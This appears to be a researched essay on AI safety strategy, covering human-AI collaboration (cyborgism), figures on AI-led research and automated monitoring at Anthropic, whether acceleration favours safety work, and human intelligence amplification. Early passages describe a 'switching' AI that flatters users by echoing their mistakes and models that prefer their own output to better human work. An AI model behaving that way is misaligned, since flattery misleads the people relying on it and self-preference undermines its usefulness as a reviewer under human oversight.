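The complementing AI was the least accurate by itself, but it and the human together did better than either did alone. Cyborgism needs this kind of partnership. Switching improved human decisions and produced the best pair, but the switching AI would have been right 7.5 percentage points more often without the human, even though the researchers had stopped training the models early to leave room for a human contribution.

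The model also assumes that a confident person never changes her mind, so agreeing with her looks harmless because she would have followed her own judgement anyway. A real doctor who confidently misremembers a dose might reconsider if the assistant disagreed, but the switching system would tend to show her advice from an AI model trained to repeat her mistake. People trust the system partly because it flatters them, and this kind of flattery makes people more confident in their mistakes.

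### How AI research is done now

Cyborgism was a plan for AI safety research, so it matters how much AI research people still lead. In September 2026, Anthropic published internal figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise.

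Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. In roughly two-thirds of the work, it collaborated with people without leading. These estimates come from about 15,000 tasks in the company's July records. One copy of Claude studied how staff had done each kind of task, and another rated how automated it was. A mistake shared by both copies could therefore affect all the estimates.

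People see only a small part of what these agents do. Automatic monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. At this scale of supervisory control, machines do most of the supervising, and people are much less involved than a researcher choosing between continuations in Loom.

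The change appears to have made research faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speedup to help from AI. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

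A test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives more reason to keep people involved. Epoch gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade its employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65% on average in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

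The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters for oversight because a model that can't recognise better work is a poor replacement for a human reviewer.

The findings from Anthropic and Epoch are compatible, because an AI can lead many separate tasks and still fall short on a whole project that needs good judgement throughout. For now, people seem to contribute most by choosing questions and recognising which results matter. But Claude's share at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a plan that relies on this human advantage may not work for long. Testing the competitiveness premise would require comparing a human-AI pair with the same AI working alone on the same research, and neither source does this.

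### Whether safety research gains more

Speeding up all AI research equally doesn't help safety catch up. Suppose safety researchers need ten more years to learn how to control a very powerful AI, and capabilities researchers need eight to build one. A tool that doubles the speed of both groups cuts these times to five and four years, so the safety work still finishes a year too late. For it to finish in time, the tool would have to speed up safety research at least 1.25 times as much as capabilities research. The doubling would also leave society four years instead of eight to prepare laws and institutions, and the tool might not speed up that work at all.

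Kees and janus had a reason to expect that tools that help people think might benefit safety research more than capabilities research. They describe safety research as wordy and philosophical, with little feedback from experiments, while capabilities research advances largely by trying things and keeping what works. Independent agents may instead benefit capabilities research more, since they do best where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program runs faster.

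But nothing prevents capabilities researchers from using the same tools to help them think. Kees and janus considered this the weakest part of their plan. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without training, keeping some software private, and abandoning the project if the risk became too great. They also saw that these precautions would be less effective the better the tools worked, because everybody will want to copy a tool that greatly speeds up research.

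There is little evidence either way. Janus reported that GPT-3 had not been much direct help with safety research, and that using it had mainly been a way to learn how language models behave. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether oversight can keep up, and they propose ways to measure both. Anthropic now reports how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research. But the company points out that safety research often needs less computing power, so the division is a poor measure of how fast each is advancing.

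### What this means for keeping people at the centre

A person can be at the centre of a project by approving every step, or by choosing its aims, judging its results and being able to stop it. The evidence is mainly against approving every step. When the AI is better at a decision, a human who can overrule it tends to make the result worse. A human who reviews only a few of the decisions slows the project less and may have time to review them properly.

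*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that a research team settle whether the human or the AI is demonstrably better at each task, what information one has that the other lacks, when they should judge independently before conferring, and when an experiment should decide between them. It rejects keeping a human "ceremonially" in the loop. For example, a safety researcher might let agents write and run the code but record her own prediction before seeing the result. These rules would need regular revision, because an AI that is worse than a human at a task may become better at it within months.

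There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a human, and the experiments mostly measured performance rather than safety. In the hotel-review example, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the pair would make 310. In a more dangerous job, those 40 extra mistakes could be worth accepting, for example if the human added 41 ordinary errors but prevented one that was 100 times as bad. But she has to be able to catch the rare disaster, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts. Human review is easier to justify when the human knows something the machine doesn't, or when the machine may be untrustworthy.

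If human involvement makes work safer but slower or less accurate, a company that keeps people at the centre will fall behind one that doesn't. Better tools can reduce this disadvantage, but they are unlikely to remove it while independent agents improve as well. The plan depends on customers who will pay for human involvement, or on laws or agreements that bind competitors too. Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. Without such customers, laws or agreements, a safety researcher who works closely with her tools may still do valuable work, but she can't assume that the most powerful AI will be built the same way.

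## Whether making humans smarter would make AI safer

An AI tool is of limited use to a researcher who can't tell whether its arguments are right. Another proposal is to make researchers themselves smarter, through genetics, brain implants or computer copies of their brains. Its supporters hope that smarter people could work out how to align very powerful AI, or would at least decide more wisely whether to build it.

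### The case for smarter researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anybody built it with current knowledge. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, that alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept thinking they could make gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but a mistake with superhuman AI might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

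Some scientists need less correction than others. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight hints in the evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations, and might expect an idea to work only when it really would. They prefer making humans smarter to having AI solve alignment, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.

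Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gives further reasons to think smarter humans would make AI safer in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Extra brainpower should help safety more than it helps people build powerful AI, because they can build a powerful AI by trial and error but have to understand it beforehand to make the first one safe. Smarter people could also cure diseases themselves, which would weaken the main argument for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work. Smarter leaders of AI companies might also see the danger and stop.

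He also applies the *reversal test*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped develop. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. By this reasoning, more intelligence probably reduces the risk. But lower intelligence might reduce it too, because a world where nobody had an IQ above 100 might never build AGI, though it would be poorer and sicker. The test also ignores the harm that the change itself could do, since laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are.

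The proposal as a whole needs three premises:

1. Enhanced people keep roughly human values.
2. Alignment, or the politics around it, yields to greater ability.
3. There is enough time.

AI safety researchers were already disputing the second premise around 2013. One possibility they discussed was that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build a safe AI, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unsafe one given a few more decades and enough computing power. A sceptic thought the second group could also build a safe one, in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing anyone. On this view, rationality and philosophical skill are in short supply, and they may not rise much with IQ above about 140. Another participant replied that what matters is how often a team is right when it *believes* it has succeeded. This is close to the argument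 about alchemists, and it seems the better question, since a team that knows it has failed can keep working.

### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection is the only proposed method already on sale. A company tests several embryos from parents who use IVF and computes a *polygenic score* for each by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence and screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

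In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought much larger changes were possible if scientists could make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, because selection could then run through several generations in a laboratory without waiting for any of them to grow up.

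A rough formula shows why a single round does so little. IQ tests have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. If parents choose the highest-scoring of $n$ embryos, the expected gain over a random choice is about

$$15 \times z_n \times b\,\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

Here $z_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average, which is 1.54 SDs for ten embryos. $R^2$ is the share of the population's IQ variance that the score predicts. The 2 is there because siblings have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people, and $b$ is how much of the score's predictive strength remains when comparing siblings.

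With an $R^2$ of 12% and $b$ equal to 1, selecting the best of ten embryos gains 5.7 points. But $b$ is probably well below 1. Parents provide homes and schooling as well as genes, and a score computed from the whole population reflects both. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found that predictions of IQ and educational achievement were on average 60% weaker within families than between them. If that figure applies directly here, the gain falls to about 2 points.

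Nucleus advertises more. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports the company's projection of a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, along with doubts about its accuracy. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one would gain about half of it, or 7 points.

*Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that selecting for one trait can also change another that shares some of the same genes. Scores based on today's adults may predict less accurately for children who grow up in a different environment. The evidence is limited even for disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, found mostly modest differences between embryos and does not recommend the method alone for routine use.

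Even small average gains can make the rarest abilities more common. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* calculates that a gain of half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points, would make an IQ of 160 about seven times as common among those who received it. If a random tenth of the population received it, the total number of people with that IQ would rise by about 60%. A gain of 2 points in the same tenth would raise the total by less than 10%.

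### Editing genes, connecting brains and copying them

Other methods aim for much larger gains. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen sets the goal of producing many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. He considers *germline engineering* the most promising route. Scientists would use editing or repeated selection to make a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ, and a child would grow from that cell.

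His estimate starts from the same 12%. A score that predicts 12% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.35 with IQ, so a genome 10 SDs above average on the score should raise IQ by a little over 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. If prediction is 60% weaker within families, the same genome would add about 20 points. More accurate scores could make up some of the loss. But nobody has ever had a score 10 SDs above average, so nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up. Even the full 50 points would put a child of average parents at 3.3 SDs (about 1 in 2,000), far short of seven.

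The main technical obstacle is the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm need a particular pattern of these marks for an embryo to develop normally, and scientists don't fully understand how to produce it in an engineered cell.

Editing adults' brain cells would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. But the editing tools have to reach huge numbers of cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit at a gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations.

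A more basic problem with brain-computer interfaces is that nobody knows what a computer should compute to make a person better at hard problems. Benson-Tilsen thinks adding links between parts of the brain, or between two brains, is more plausible because neurons can already use signals from other neurons. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain and about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that connections matter for intelligence. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a major effect would need over a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

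*Whole brain emulation* means scanning a brain and running it as software, which could then run faster or in many copies. Scientists partly understand what neurons do within a second but know little about the slower changes that thinking also depends on. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview cites a prediction market that gave emulation a 48% chance of arriving by 2039. Another replies that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, because traders prefer bets that pay out soon.

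| Method | Possible gain | Delay before an enhanced person does research | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | About 2 to 7 IQ points | 20–25 years | How well scores predict differences between siblings |
| Germline engineering | About 20 to 50 points | 25–35 years with heavy funding | Whether the children would be healthy, and whether effects add up so far outside the normal range |
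| Editing adult brains | At most 30 to 45 points | Unknown, but no childhood | Whether the edits reach enough cells and still work in adults |
| Brain interfaces | Unknown | Unknown, but no childhood | Whether more connections make anyone smarter |
| Brain emulation | Unknown, possibly very large | Unknown | Whether the copy keeps the person's values |

The delays include an estimated 20 to 25 years from birth to doing research, a figure from a commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026). For germline engineering, they also include 5 to 10 years for development, which is how long Benson-Tilsen thinks it might take with $200 million to $1 billion in funding. Actual funding is far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation, planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to all kinds of human self-enhancement.

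### Whether enhanced people would speed up AI too

The more talented people there are, the more of them AI companies can hire. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen collects the best arguments he can find against his own proposal, several of which he doesn't accept. One is that enhancement would especially speed up the search for new AI methods, because that search depends mainly on hard ideas. It is also hard to regulate because it doesn't need a giant data centre. Adding people may help alignment research less, because researchers have fewer useful experiments to run, their ideas combine less easily, and each has to absorb many known obstacles before contributing. Regulation may gain least, because it depends on officials who are already adults and mostly need time to understand the danger.

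As with AI tools, making humans smarter helps only if it speeds up safety work more than capabilities work. There is some reason to expect this, because the number of people with the rarest abilities would grow by the largest proportion. If a tenth of people gain half a standard deviation, the number with an IQ above 160 rises by about 60%, but the number above 130 rises by only about 20%. A field that depends on the rarest talent therefore gains more than one that mainly needs many capable engineers. This favours alignment over scaling up known methods, but not over the search for new AI methods, which may need the same rare people.

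The hope that smarter leaders would stop building dangerous AI is harder to defend. The heads of major AI companies have already signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they continue to build it. Some may think that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build it first. Being smarter wouldn't free them from this competition, though it might help someone design an agreement that would.

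A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes a similar point about intelligent people generally. Millions of people have an IQ above 145, nearly all of them have had a chance to hear about the risk, and almost none work on it. The commenter concludes that strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen calls this his most important open question. The evidence is ambiguous, because most people of any ability work on what they know and get paid for, and they may have heard the arguments and reasonably disagreed. Still, it counts against the idea that smart people will see the danger almost automatically.

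### Whether enhanced people could be trusted

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" because a modestly enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI trained to sound friendly might have nothing like friendliness inside it. Critics see a double standard, arguing that someone who fears machines smarter than people should also fear people with IQs of 300 and an ordinary desire for status.

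The comparison is fair for extreme enhancement but weaker for a gain of 20 or 50 IQ points. A person with that gain would still need sleep, could be in only one place, and would live among others of similar ability. But sharing a human brain design doesn't guarantee good character, since some brilliant people have done terrible things. Benson-Tilsen gives the analogy of a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Raising IQ alone could likewise make a whole society more powerful without giving it more self-control.

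Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in a well-designed institution. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that people have some chance of telling who is truly kind. This works for adults, but nobody can inspect the character of an embryo, and Benson-Tilsen considers germline engineering the most promising method. An institution could enhance many children and later invite only the trustworthy ones to work on alignment, but the others would be just as intelligent and could work for anyone.

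A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* suggests offering free intelligence enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement, such as greater compassion, but concedes that somebody would have to define moral improvement. Another problem is that parents would be accepting the offer on behalf of a child who can't decide for themselves.

Values could also drift after enhancement, and the risk is greatest for emulation. The deeper brain structures that shape motivation are more varied than the cortex, which makes them harder to model, and engineers would fill gaps in the copy with whatever made it work. A partly successful emulation might amount to a new kind of AGI whose size isn't limited by a skull. For these reasons, Benson-Tilsen writes in *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026) that he would need to change his mind about safety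 before recommending funding for emulation.

Genetically enhanced children would have human brains, but they might grow up in odd circumstances. Their parents might be unusually reckless about technology or might enlist them in a cause. Other people might envy or persecute them. Teachers and friends would find it harder to follow their reasoning and notice when they were wrong. If human judgement fails in unfamiliar situations, as Wei Dai fears, these children would meet such situations early. Good schools and a large group of peers would probably help, though a close-knit group could also make the same mistakes.

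### Who would get it

Demand for embryo screening seems likely to be high. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that the companies selling it pressure parents to make their children compete from the start of life. Unequal access could make AI less safe by concentrating power or setting countries against each other when they need to agree on limits for AI. A government that feared a rival's enhanced scientists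 might hurry its own AI programme.

Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement should be open to everyone, partly because restricting it would be unjust and hard to enforce. Wide access would also strengthen the majority who don't want anyone to build dangerous AI. It would rule out reserving enhancement for safety researchers, an idea that participants in the 2013 discussion mostly thought impractical. One of them could imagine it working only if the method had a side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only the most committed would accept.

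### The time it would take

A child conceived in 2026 after embryo selection would start research around 2050. Even with immediate funding, the first people born through germline engineering would start research between about 2051 and 2061. If research continues at Anthropic's recent pace, then long before these enhanced humans finish school, AI may be too advanced for them to help.

One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that the delay would be even longer, about 50 years, because regulators would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before allowing a second with larger changes. Implants and emulation could in theory be faster, and *Biological superintelligence* proposes using AI that is still weaker than humans to speed up work on them. A reply to it says neither is likely to arrive before AGI.

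Benson-Tilsen answers that nobody should be confident AGI is near, and that bringing enhancement forward by ten years is worthwhile if AGI might be decades away. The value of funding that brings the first enhanced researchers forward from 40 years away to 30, for example, depends heavily on the yearly chance of AGI.

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance they arrive before AGI, in 40 years | In 30 years |
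|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 40% |
| 15% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The faster schedule adds ten percentage points if the annual chance is 3%, but less than one point if it is 15%. The pace of AI in 2026 makes 3% hard to believe unless something slows development.

This is why Yudkowsky and Soares pair the proposal with a halt. They write that the proposal is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They think enhanced researchers would lose a race against AI companies even if such researchers existed today, because solving alignment would take them years or decades, while the companies would only need to build something powerful. Benson-Tilsen also calls a pause important, though he would pursue enhancement without one.

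If the first enhanced researchers start in 25 to 35 years and then need 10 to 20 more, the halt would have to last 35 to 55 years. An agreement that held for that long would be a remarkable safety measure in itself and would provide most of the safety. Enhancement would offer a way for the halt to end well. Ordinary researchers could also use the time, so the benefit of enhancement is the number of years it saves compared with relying on them alone. If the 2013 sceptic was right that ordinary researchers need 50 to 150 years, enhancement could save anywhere from nothing to over a century.

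Some people would align AI first and then use it to develop human enhancement quickly and safely. This plan is attractive if unenhanced researchers can align AI, but the proposal to enhance humans first assumes they can't, in which case the plan couldn't start.

### What evidence would help decide

Researchers could start testing the argument about alchemists now by asking scientists in fields with slow feedback to record how confident they are that an idea will work, then checking the results years later. If the most able scientists were much better calibrated than very good ones, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim. If calibration stopped improving well below the highest level of ability, the 2013 sceptic would seem to be right, and training in judgement might achieve more than a higher IQ.

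Researchers could get evidence on whether enhancement would speed up AI danger by following a few hundred exceptionally gifted students who have studied the case for and against AI risk, and counting how many go into safety, capabilities or neither. If clearly more went into capabilities than safety, the case for open access to enhancement would be weaker.

For the genetic methods, the most useful data would come from siblings. The 50-point estimate would be more credible if a genetic score predicted IQ differences between siblings nearly as well as differences between strangers. Healthy monkeys born from heavily engineered cells would also support the estimate, but unexpected illness or odd behaviour in them would count strongly against it.

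The plan to make humans smart enough in time to make AI safer would be much more realistic if a binding international limit on AI development survived its first serious violation. The plan would be largely unnecessary if an AI outperformed the best human alignment researchers on work that people could check.
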